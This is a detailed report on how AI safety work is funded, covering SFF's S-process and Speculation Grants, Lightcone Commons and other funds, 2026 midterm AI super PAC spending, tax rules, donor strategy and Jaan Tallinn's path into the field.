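Many committees fund whatever most members can accept, but in the S-process one evaluator with a large budget can fund an applicant that the others ignore. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. Three evaluators in the "Freedom" track supplied $1.561 million of it, and the six in the Main track supplied $46,000. The Main evaluators may have liked MIRI more than their $46,000 suggests, since the Freedom evaluators' money would have reduced the value that everyone else's curves assigned to giving MIRI more, as Omar's money did for X.

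SFF also includes a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the human evaluators' curves. This helps applicants with broad but mild support. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 in 2025 from the simulated evaluator, far more than from the twelve human evaluators combined.

### The 2026 main round

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round in 2026. Tallinn is providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, for a total of $63.13 million across 115 grants. The average grant is about $550,000, up from $390,000 in 2025.

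| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track (six people) | $6–12M | $14.97M | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom track (three) | $2–4M | $13.99M | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness track (three) | $2–4M | $1.80M | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $3.58M | none | $10.40M |
| Total | $10–20M | $34.33M | $14–28M | $63.13M |

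Tallinn's share alone exceeds the top of the estimate, so Moskovitz's arrival doesn't fully explain the overshoot. SFF's 2023 and 2025 rounds also exceeded their estimates, so applicants have good reason to treat the published range as a minimum.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund set up the special tracks in 2024 for work on what its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) calls fairness (using AI to empower people who have little power) and freedom (avoiding concentrations of authority). But the tracks are a poor guide to what the money is for, because any evaluator can fund any eligible applicant. In 2025 the Freedom evaluators directed $13.99 million, while applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million. If 2026 was similar, the $31.22 million mainly reflects how much Tallinn and Moskovitz trusted three people's judgement.

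*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of SFF's $34.33 million at about $29 million. Most of the rest went to biosecurity and to many causes with small shares, such as longevity and fertility.

### Too many applications and an argument about vetoes

The evaluators had about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. SFF told them to expect 30 hours of work, an average of nine minutes per proposal. Each evaluator had to skim every proposal and form opinions on at least 50. One evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the required tasks took much more than 30 hours, that the software had many bugs, and that they had probably read no application in full.

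The same evaluator noticed that some curves didn't match the opinions of the people who drew them. One colleague initially valued further money at zero once any applicant had $1.7 million, then changed some of the curves when challenged. This is a serious problem for the S-process because its results depend on the numbers people enter. Still, the evaluator thought SFF's grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget. That's a guess based on seeing one round from the inside, but the evaluator had no obvious reason to flatter SFF.

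Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF, replied that it had fixed the worst bug within a day and that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but remained positive overall. He already knew the process and many of the applicants, but still felt he had far too little time.

Even if each of the twelve evaluators spent 60 hours, double the official figure, they allocated about $88,000 per hour. An average Coefficient grantmaker responsible for $10 million a year allocates about $5,000 per hour. With so little time per dollar, SFF must be relying heavily on what its evaluators already know about the field.

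SFF also had a dispute about who could block a grant. SFC can decline to process a grant that it thinks might do more harm than good, and it says it doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine organisations for opinions on 30–35 contested proposals. SFC first told evaluators that the panel could veto grants. It later explained in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) that the panel only gives advice, and SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the confusion. According to Manifund, Ashkie also acknowledged that the 2026 process had delayed decisions and upset some evaluators, and that SFC hadn't processed some of the grants they recommended.

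SFC chose the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Its members know the field well, but they may also compete with the applicants for money. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but not who gave them, so an evaluator can't tell whether an objection came from one of the applicant's rivals.

On October 3, three days after announcing the results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. It said it had since learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. SFF had already paid him a Speculation Grant, but the funders won't pay the rest. This broke no rule, because the funders always had the final decision, but it shows that applicants can't safely rely on a grant SFF recommends until the money arrives.

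### Speculation Grants

SFF created Speculation Grants for applicants who can't wait for a full round. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget of around $400,000–500,000 and can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

If the same applicant later wins a recommendation in a full round, SFF subtracts the earlier grant from the recommended amount. An applicant that received $50,000 early and then wins a $200,000 recommendation gets another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

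Speculators' budgets then grow or shrink depending on how the round's evaluators value their grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide to the scheme, gives the example of a Speculator called Alice, who starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the fictional Beta Institute. The evaluators' curves later imply that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best one. This $33,000 is her score. Tallinn decides what multiple of their scores Speculators get back, and in this example he chooses three. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000. If she is also an evaluator in that round, SFF leaves her own curves out of the calculation.

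This is a clever way to find people with good judgement, but it rewards Speculators for predicting the evaluators' opinions. If Alice made an excellent grant that the evaluators disliked, her budget would shrink.

SFF's 2025 figures allow a rough check of how closely Speculators' grants matched the round's recommendations. Speculators had already paid about $6.7 million to applicants who later won recommendations, and only $0.59 million of this, about 9 per cent, exceeded what the round recommended. But overpayments to seven organisations on SFF's list account for the whole $0.59 million, so the figure leaves out any applicant that received a Speculation Grant and then nothing from the round. Those would be the most important disagreements.

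Speculators are also gatekeepers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Applicants normally need a Speculation Grant to enter a round, and over 95 per cent of those evaluated in past rounds had one, according to SFF. Much of the rejection therefore happens before the round, when no Speculator funds an application, which helps explain why more than half of the roughly 200 proposals in 2026 won money.

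### How Lightcone Commons changes the method

Habryka, who helped design the S-process, opened Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Any large donor can join the platform, which grew out of software used for SFF and for Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* advertised a 60-day response time. The programme received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million and recommended $9.62 million.

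On the new platform, evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and donors can rank evaluators, projects or both. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Suppose one donor is giving $3 million and wants a project to get $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 and neither gains much by waiting for the other to go first.

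Habryka dropped several SFF rules, so applicants don't need a Speculation Grant, evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and nobody has to attend meetings. No donor or evaluator can block another donor's grant, although the platform's payment service may refuse to handle one. Donors can also give people they choose a budget for immediate grants. The first dollars allocated to a project in the next round repay its immediate grant.

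He also removed the special treatment of matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025. SFF promises to match outside donations up to a limit, and its software gives a boost to applicants who choose this over a plain grant. The evaluator who criticised SFF's 2026 round thought few colleagues understood how the boost worked. At Lightcone Commons, evaluators judge for themselves whether a match would bring in extra money.

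Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money donors give on their advice. On a $45 million round that is about $900,000, or $60,000 each if the fifteen confirmed evaluators shared it equally. The pay should attract capable people and persuade them to spend more time on the work, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like.

The first round attracted about $45 million, more than the $15–25 million Habryka had expected. He had planned to announce recommendations around October 23. By November 1 the platform had published no results, though at least one applicant, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, said it had been granted $275,000. It's too early to tell whether the method has improved the choices.

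### What a panel can't easily do

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the evaluator who criticised SFF, compares the s-process with a foundation. A foundation can make private grants, remember how a grantee performed and offer money on condition that the grantee changes its plans. An evaluator hired for one round has little power to do any of this. A commenter added that such evaluators can't do active grantmaking either, because they can't promise a founder money and then return to their usual jobs.

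SFC replied that three to six evaluators usually return each year, and that its staff and the Speculators provide some continuity. Habryka's main counter-argument is that evaluators on a panel criticise one another in front of the funder. Foundation colleagues share a reputation, so they have an incentive to present a united front. Open criticism helps a donor who wants to hear the case against a grant, and Lightcone's direct grantors may make up for some of the panel's weaknesses. But a panel would struggle to create something like Resolution, which needed one funder to negotiate a $160 million plan in six weeks.

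### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

Donors of any size could give to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers decided where the money went. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 on average. Many went to individuals and new projects that were too small for a large foundation to investigate.

LTFF was unusually open in its early years. Its managers published payout reports under their own names, such as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues' *July 2021* (2021), which covers $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients. These reports let donors examine the managers' choices, but the managers wrote them within months of the grants, too soon to know how most of the work had turned out. They still struggled to keep up, and the July 2021 report opens with a note that it is substantially delayed. The last report covers grants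 up to March 2024.

Manifund found that LTFF gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, spread over 100–200 grants, but only $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025. Its parent, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. This was a serious handicap for a fund that specialised in small, unusual grants. Of the roughly $3.7 million LTFF had left, its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to start a successor.

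The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It typically makes grants of $10,000–150,000 to new projects and has promised quarterly reports. EA Funds reasons that new donors will soon want large organisations to support, and that most large organisations begin with a small grant. Pooling also helps small donors, since a manager who reads hundreds of applications will find projects that a lone donor would never hear about. But the fund's stated response time is six to eight weeks, and it warns applicants on its form that they may wait longer. By November 1 it had listed no grants, so for now donors have to rely on Lundin's plans rather than a record.

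### A fast fund with one manager

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) also pools several donors' money, but one person does nearly all the work. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has made more than 150 grants since then, and Manifund expects it to give about $40 million in 2026. That would be three times as much as each of Coefficient's AI staff moves now.

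AISTOF has no application form, so a researcher who doesn't know Zhang depends on him noticing their proposal elsewhere. Outsiders can see little of what he funds. Manifund's grant database puts AISTOF's lifetime giving at $47 million but itemises only 9 per cent of it. The itemised part includes 28 grants worth $2.77 million that Zhang made through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026.

AISTOF also helps fund slower programmes, such as the Alignment Project at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute received more than 800 applications for the project's first round, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60.

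### Regrantors and small grants

A regrantor gets a budget and makes grants without needing a committee's approval. FTX's Future Fund tried this on a large scale in 2022. The main platform for regranting today is Manifund, where ordinary donors can fund the same public proposals as regrantors. In the first ten months of 2026, about 167 projects received $7.05 million there, an average of $42,000 each. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, runs the $500,000 Falcon Fund, which aims to decide within a week.

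Regrantors are quick because they often know the people they fund. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a regrantor who allocates a private donor's money on Lightcone Commons writes that they have usually preferred to fund people whose good work they have already seen. This saves weeks of checking and is often sensible for a small grant, but it puts capable people who live far from the field's social centres at a disadvantage.

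BlueDot Impact is more open to applicants it doesn't know. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, the form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants wait five days on average. People changing careers can ask for up to $200,000 and wait about 12 days. By November 1, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million through the two programmes. The 1,181 Rapid Grants average less than $3,000, so more than half of the money must have gone to the 95 career-change grants, at roughly $59,000 each.

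BlueDot can reasonably check its smallest grants lightly, because a mistake wastes little money. The same checks would be harder to defend for a $200,000 career grant. BlueDot also offers new projects Seed Grants of $20,000–200,000, which take about four weeks.

grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, tried an open competition instead. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, provided $1 million for grants of $5,000–50,000, and three reviewers aimed to decide within a month, according to Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. They received 581 applications, screened out 143, endorsed 91 and funded 33. That is an acceptance rate of under 6 per cent. Assuming they endorsed everyone they funded, 58 applicants convinced a reviewer and still got nothing.

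Reviewers in this round liked more projects than they had money to fund, which complicates Coefficient's claim that the field is shorter of grantmakers than of money. The claim could still be true, since a project endorsed for a $30,000 grant might not meet a large foundation's funding bar.

### Speed, cost and results

| Channel | Typical grant | Time to a decision | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
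| SFF main round | $550,000 on average in 2026 | Over five months | Grants, amounts and most evaluators' names |
| Lightcone Commons | No results by November 1 | About two months planned; monthly rounds later | Most evaluators' names |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–150,000 | Six to eight weeks stated; longer at present | No grants listed by November 1 |
| AISTOF | About $100,000 through Manifund in 2026 | No published figure | A small part of its grants |
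| Manifund | $42,000 on average in 2026 | Days, at best | Proposals and grants |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Under $3,000 on average | Five days on average | Number of grants and total |
| grantmaking.ai | $30,000 on average | About a month planned | Most of each application, and results |

Few of these funders publish their running costs, but staff numbers give a rough idea. If each full-time worker costs $200,000 a year, AISTOF spends about 0.5 per cent of its expected 2026 giving on staff, Coefficient 1.5 per cent, SFF 3 per cent and Manifund 5 per cent. SFF's figure leaves out its evaluators. Lightcone's fees add 5 per cent. Overhead is a poor basis for choosing between these channels, because even a modest difference in grant quality would outweigh it.

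None of these percentages include the time people spend applying. If each grantmaking.ai application took five hours, applicants spent about 88 hours for every project funded. BlueDot's form takes 15 minutes, so even a very low acceptance rate would waste little time. Lightcone Commons imports live applications from LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so a rejected applicant can try again without starting over.

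It is still unclear whether fast grants do as much good as slow ones. SFF's Speculation Grants come closest to a test, but they only allow one group's opinion to be compared with another's. The grantmaking.ai round could provide a better test. In a year or two, someone could check what share of the 33 funded projects had finished what they proposed, and compare it with the share among the 58 that reviewers endorsed but didn't fund. The funded projects were probably stronger to begin with, so the fairest comparison would be between those just above and just below the cut-off. Since most of the applications are public, an outsider could do much of this work.

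## What can a person achieve by giving directly?

The grantmaking.ai round ended with about 58 projects that reviewers had endorsed but couldn't fund. At the round's average of $30,000, a well-paid engineer could pay for one of them this week without anyone's approval. Individuals can give early and quickly, and can support work that an institution would find awkward, but nobody else has to check their choices.

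### Going first

An individual donor can spend a week on a request for $20,000, but a grantmaker who has to move $30 million a year can't. Angel investors play a similar role when they buy into start-ups that are still too small for venture capital firms. If the project does well, a foundation can fund its expansion later. An evaluator from SFF's 2024 round thought Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) could easily miss individuals, new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and anyone who needed money quickly.

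An early donor deserves less credit than a project's later funding suggests. Suppose someone gives $20,000 each to ten new projects, nine of them fail, and a foundation gives $2 million to the tenth. If the foundation would have found that project a year later anyway, the donor's $200,000 bought a one-year head start, not $2 million of work. The foundation would also have spent its $2 million on something else. An early gift matters most when the founders would otherwise have given up or taken another job, and a donor can ask them about that before giving.

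Speed is less of an advantage for individual donors than it used to be, because BlueDot and SFF's Speculators already approve some grants within a week. An individual's quick decision now helps mainly when a project doesn't fit any of these programmes or the people who run them don't know the applicant.

Recipients also value money that doesn't come from the main funders. The same SFF evaluator wrote in January 2025 that some groups got about 80 per cent of their income from Good Ventures. A $10,000 gift barely changes that share, but a few hundred such gifts would. US charities also have a legal reason to want many donors. To count as a public charity, a group normally needs at least a third of its support to come from the public, and one person's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of the group's total support over five years. Groups that inspect AI companies also have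 to be careful about who funds them, since money from a company's own foundation would make their findings less credible.

### What the law allows

US law bars private foundations from spending money on election campaigns. If a foundation earmarks a grant for lobbying, it owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, and another 100 per cent if it doesn't correct the mistake. It can give general support to a charity that lobbies, but the charity's lobbying is also limited. Under a formula that most charities can choose, a charity may spend 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, and a falling share of the rest. A charity with a $2 million budget can spend $250,000 on lobbying, and no charity using the formula can spend more than $1 million.

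An individual can give any amount to a 501(c)(4) or to a super PAC, a committee that may spend freely for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. For 2025–26, an individual can give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and the general election. Foreign citizens without permanent residence, including researchers on work visas, can't give to candidates or super PACs.

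A donor who uses this freedom gives up the tax deduction. A donor who earns $400,000, itemises deductions and pays a top federal rate of 35 per cent saves $3,500 in tax by giving $10,000 to a 501(c)(3), so the gift costs $6,500. (Since 2026, only the part of a year's giving above 0.5 per cent of income is deductible. If this is the donor's only gift that year, the first $2,000 earns no deduction and the cost is $7,200.) Giving $10,000 to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC costs the full $10,000. For the same cost, the donor could have given a charity about $15,400, so the 501(c)(4) or super PAC has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

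Donors who take the standard deduction can deduct at most $1,000 of gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, so they lose very little by choosing the 501(c)(4).

### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first big test of campaign donations aimed at AI policy. Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). It wants light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who favour more regulation. Both networks have a Democratic arm and a Republican arm.

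The dollar amounts in the table come from official filings compiled in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $29.7M by September 30 | $80.8M by late November |
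| Spent for or against federal candidates | $26.4M by December 1 | $37.3M by late November |
| Largest sources | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), $24.3M | Andreessen Horowitz, $50M; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25M |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $15.0M for him | $8.2M against him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Public First's total excludes about $4.35 million that its lead committee passed to its two sister committees, to avoid counting that money twice. Most of the $80.8 million on the other side arrived early. Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million and spending $11.0 million from August to December 2025.

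Both sides have announced much larger sums. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First Action said it had passed $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Part of the difference is money that never went to a super PAC, since both networks include a 501(c)(4) that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's figure also seems to have included promised money, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

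Who spent more depends on what one counts. In the filings, Leading the Future outspent Public First by about 1.4 to 1. But Public First told reporters that it had put more than $63 million into the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for its opponents. The larger totals probably include issue advertising, gifts to other committees and state races, none of which count as spending on federal candidates.

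Public First spent 57 per cent of its reported candidate money on Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the primary in June, although Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. He might have done worse without the help, and the race also hurt the other side. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and Brockman withdrew his second gift after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Donors who gave to elect Bores couldn't have counted on either result.

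The money is more likely to have mattered in closer and cheaper contests. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But it's impossible to say how these races would have gone without the spending.

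Leading the Future's better win rate does not show that it spent its money well either, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), yet Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

An individual who gave $10,000 to Public First's super PACs added about 0.03 per cent to what they raised. The same gift to a candidate's own campaign probably buys more advertising, because television stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election and can charge outside groups more. The candidate also controls how to spend it. But if someone gave Bores the full $7,000, half of it was for a general election he never reached, and his campaign could not keep that $3,500 to pay for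 the primary.

### "Unhobbled" donors and the case for lobbying

In 2026 some people in the field began calling for "unhobbled" donors, individuals who give quickly, choose recipients themselves, do without the tax deduction and put their names to the cause. These advocates argue that institutions can't do this. A foundation has a reputation to protect, the OpenAI Foundation is unlikely to fund work that hurts OpenAI, and a pooled fund averages its donors' opinions. Independent donors could start projects that larger funders will later want to expand. Those whose money is tied up could ask another donor to fund AI safety now in exchange for funding that donor's favourite cause later.

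Under a related proposal, individuals would stop giving to research and give to lobbying groups instead. The argument is that foundations already fund research generously, but most of them can fund very little lobbying.

For the donor in the tax example, lobbying is worth funding only if it does about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as research. Two estimates suggest that such a gap is plausible. The SFF evaluator thought groups that Good Ventures wouldn't support faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did. Coefficient estimated in 2025 that the gifts it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. But neither estimate is specifically about lobbying, and Coefficient's staff were rating gifts they had picked themselves. Both estimates are also far below the strongest version of the "unhobbled" argument,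 which is that such donors can achieve orders of magnitude more than large grantmakers.

Money for lobbying is also less scarce than it was. Public First Action raised $80 million, about half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections, so it can go to lobbying and public campaigns. Money is probably scarcer for small groups that don't want to depend on an AI company. Their independence matters because critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would help its own business, as Citation Needed's *Public First* notes.

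Money spent on lobbying goes further when the aim is to block a bill, because blocking one in Congress is much easier than passing one. This puts donors who want new federal safety rules at a disadvantage. A Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But his own side needs Congress to pass a law if it wants to override state laws, and safety advocates would only have to block it. Public opinion also helps safety advocates. In NDTV Profit's report on the election, a former adviser to President Biden predicts that members of Congress will fear voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. If so, safety lobbyists are more likely to succeed, but they also deserve less of the credit when they do.

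The advice to give publicly is sound, but the field's biggest political effort has raised most of its money without disclosing the donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming its sources. By the end of September, Public First Action had given them $24.3 million, about four-fifths of what they had raised. Named individuals gave them at least $4.3 million, more than three-quarters of it from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

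The argument is also less urgent than it was, because its supporters wanted donors to act before the midterms, which are over. The case for hurrying now depends more on the next Congress, the 2028 campaign and how soon Anthropic's newly rich staff begin to give.

### How one donor chose

In November 2024, a donor who had previously supported animal causes and academic research explained online why they were switching to AI policy. They had avoided the subject for years because they disliked it, and had come to think that was a bad reason.

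The donor first compared technical research with policy. They reasoned that a gift to research matters most if total spending ends up close to the cost of solving alignment, just as a vote matters most in a tied election. Their median guess was that solving it would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion, so the two amounts seemed unlikely to be close. But they were unsure of both numbers, and in a rough model with wide ranges for each, policy came out about three times as good as research. Somewhat more pessimistic assumptions raised the ratio above 1,000. Research could come out ahead if alignment had close to an even chance of being solved without regulation. The donor admitted that they had chosen policy before building the model, so the model is better read as a check on their view than as its source.

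Next they listed every AI policy organisation they could find, more than two dozen, and spent one or two hours on each. To save time, they stopped researching an organisation as soon as they found a reason not to give to it. They ruled out the Future of Life Institute because of its large endowment. They also ruled out a Washington research centre, partly because it had already received $105 million from Open Philanthropy and partly because its reports seemed to have little to do with extinction risk. The groups that did well included MIRI, Palisade (which demonstrates AI's hacking abilities to policymakers) and PauseAI, a volunteer movement campaigning for an international treaty.

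The donor had been sceptical of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, until they read its funding pitch on Manifund. They still thought the best policy groups were a better use of the money, but gave Lightcone $200 as a reward for explaining itself so well.

The donor is unusually candid about their reasoning, so readers can disagree with it at every step. The reasoning also shows how much a few personal rules can decide. The donor preferred not to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded, because they distrusted its judgement on AI policy. That rule reduces displacement, since a large funder can't cut a grant it was never going to make. But it also excludes many groups that professional investigators had liked, based on one person's view of those investigators.

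Publishing one's reasoning can also influence other people's giving. After the SFF evaluator posted a list of underfunded groups in January 2025, one reader wrote that it had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned so they could donate sooner.

### Bad advice and the unilateralist's curse

Most new donors have little idea whom to trust. In *I make several million dollars per year*, a young online entrepreneur with about $2 million asked a forum how to use it to reduce the threat from AI. Some respondents wanted governments to stop the development of advanced AI, while another warned against lobbying politicians for a pause. Several recommended their own work, including someone with a gene-editing company who hoped to make future humans more intelligent. A MIRI employee wrote that there might soon be a strong case for funding MIRI, but that it rested on information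 they couldn't share.

The best replies were about how to give. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any adviser in the field was reliable enough to follow blindly, and wasn't sure whether to recommend his own fund. He suggested spending a few hours picking one or two organisations, asking publicly for criticism of them, and repeating this until a choice withstood the criticism. Another person advised making a few small gifts first and saving the large one for the end of the year. A third suggested joining SFF as a Speculator with about $400,000, which would let the donor see applications and read what other funders thought of them.

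According to one reply, many projects in the field probably have the opposite of their intended effect. An independent donor can do damage by funding one of them. If a public campaign turns AI safety into a partisan issue, everyone working on it suffers, including the people who refused to fund the campaign. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides what happens, and that person has often made the biggest mistake.

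The effect can be strong. Suppose ten donors each judge a project separately, and each has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, or the reverse.

| Who has to say yes | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of ten donors | 83% | Almost 100% |
| Any three of ten donors | 21% | Almost 100% |

Ten independent funders would support nearly all the good projects that a single funder would have missed, but also most of the harmful ones. If a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, moving from one funder to ten is worthwhile only when good projects outnumber harmful ones by more than four to one. Requiring three donors to agree before a project is funded keeps almost all of the benefit and removes most of the danger.

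Real donors read the same forums and make some of the same mistakes, so ten donors provide fewer than ten independent opinions. Most research grants can't do much harm beyond wasting money, so the curse is a weak objection to them. It is a much stronger objection to publicity, lobbying and election campaigns, which are what "unhobbled" donors hope to fund.

A donor can guard against making a bad grant by finding out why nobody else has funded the project. If three informed funders looked at a campaign and thought it would backfire, that is good evidence against it. If they never saw it, or can't legally fund it, their lack of support isn't evidence about its quality. Funders often keep their reasons private, so the donor may have to ask them directly.

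### Donor lotteries, and when to use a fund

Reviewing 25 organisations for one or two hours each takes 25–50 hours. If a donor values their time at $100 an hour, that is $2,500–5,000, a quarter to a half of a $10,000 gift but less than 1 per cent of a $1 million gift. Donors also duplicate much of this work, because a hundred of them may read the same 25 websites. Publishing notes reduces this duplication, as does giving through a platform such as Manifund, where donors can see how much a project has already raised.

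A donor lottery is a more radical way to save time. Suppose 100 people each put $10,000 into a pot, and a random draw picks one of them to direct the whole $1 million. Each person has a 1 per cent chance of directing $1 million, so on average they still direct $10,000, but only the winner has to do the research. If each donor would have spent 40 hours on it, the lottery cuts the total from 4,000 hours to 40. With $1 million to give, the winner could also justify spending several hundred hours, visiting the organisations or paying for expert advice. Groups that wouldn't prepare a plan for a $10,000 donor might well prepare one for a $1 million donor. The money goes to a charity whoever wins, so every participant can take the tax deduction. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have run lotteries like this since the 2010s.

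A lottery only makes sense for someone who would be happy with a 1 per cent chance of directing the larger sum. It suits a person who thinks they would choose well with more time, but it is much less suitable for someone who wants to support a particular friend's project, since they will probably lose. It also gives up some of the variety that makes individual donors valuable, because one person's opinions replace those of a hundred. The winner can make a large mistake alone, though they can also give the pot to a fund if they find they have nothing to add.

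For many people with $10,000 to give, a fund is the simpler choice. A 5 per cent fee on that amount is $500, while a careful search taking 40 hours, at $100 an hour, costs $4,000. The fee reaches $4,000 only when the gift is about $80,000. Even then, the donor has to choose at least as well as the fund's managers, who have seen hundreds of applications.

Direct giving is more attractive when the donor knows something the fund managers don't. A machine learning engineer may have worked with an applicant for years, and someone who has worked in a state legislature may know which lobbyists get meetings. Direct giving also makes sense for lobbying and elections, where most charitable funds can do little. A donor lottery doesn't help with gifts to candidates, because the winner would still face the $7,000 cap. A hundred people giving separately could provide $700,000.

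## How are wealthy people brought to fund AI safety?

Jaan Tallinn alone is putting $34.1 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, as much as 3,410 people giving $10,000 each. Because one new donor can give so much, several organisations now specialise in finding and advising rich people. But most of the field's best-known donors became interested before those organisations existed, or without any obvious help from them.

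### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped found Skype and sold his shares after eBay bought the company. In 2007, while looking for something new to do, he came across an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who warned that AI smarter than people could end human civilisation. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect and order Yudkowsky's more than 1,000 articles and posts, then spent most of a year reading them. He emailed Yudkowsky, and in 2009 they met in California and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave $5,000 to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

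Tallinn met Yudkowsky in 2009, a year before the AI company DeepMind was founded. These dates don't fit the account in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), which traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in DeepMind.

The idea of recursive self-improvement convinced Tallinn. An AI that is good at designing AI could improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and soon become impossible for anyone to switch off. In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, he said that he checks an argument as he would check code, and if he can't find a bug, he gives the argument some probability of being right.

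In May 2011 Jaan Tallinn discussed whether MIRI's work could be useful with two sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky compares the work to designing Facebook before the internet. Tallinn replies that he puts the chance of people dying in an AI disaster at a double-digit percentage, and that someone with a terminal disease doesn't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Amodei wasn't persuaded. He thought nobody knew what this "bomb" looked like, or whether there was one, so trying to defuse it might set it off.

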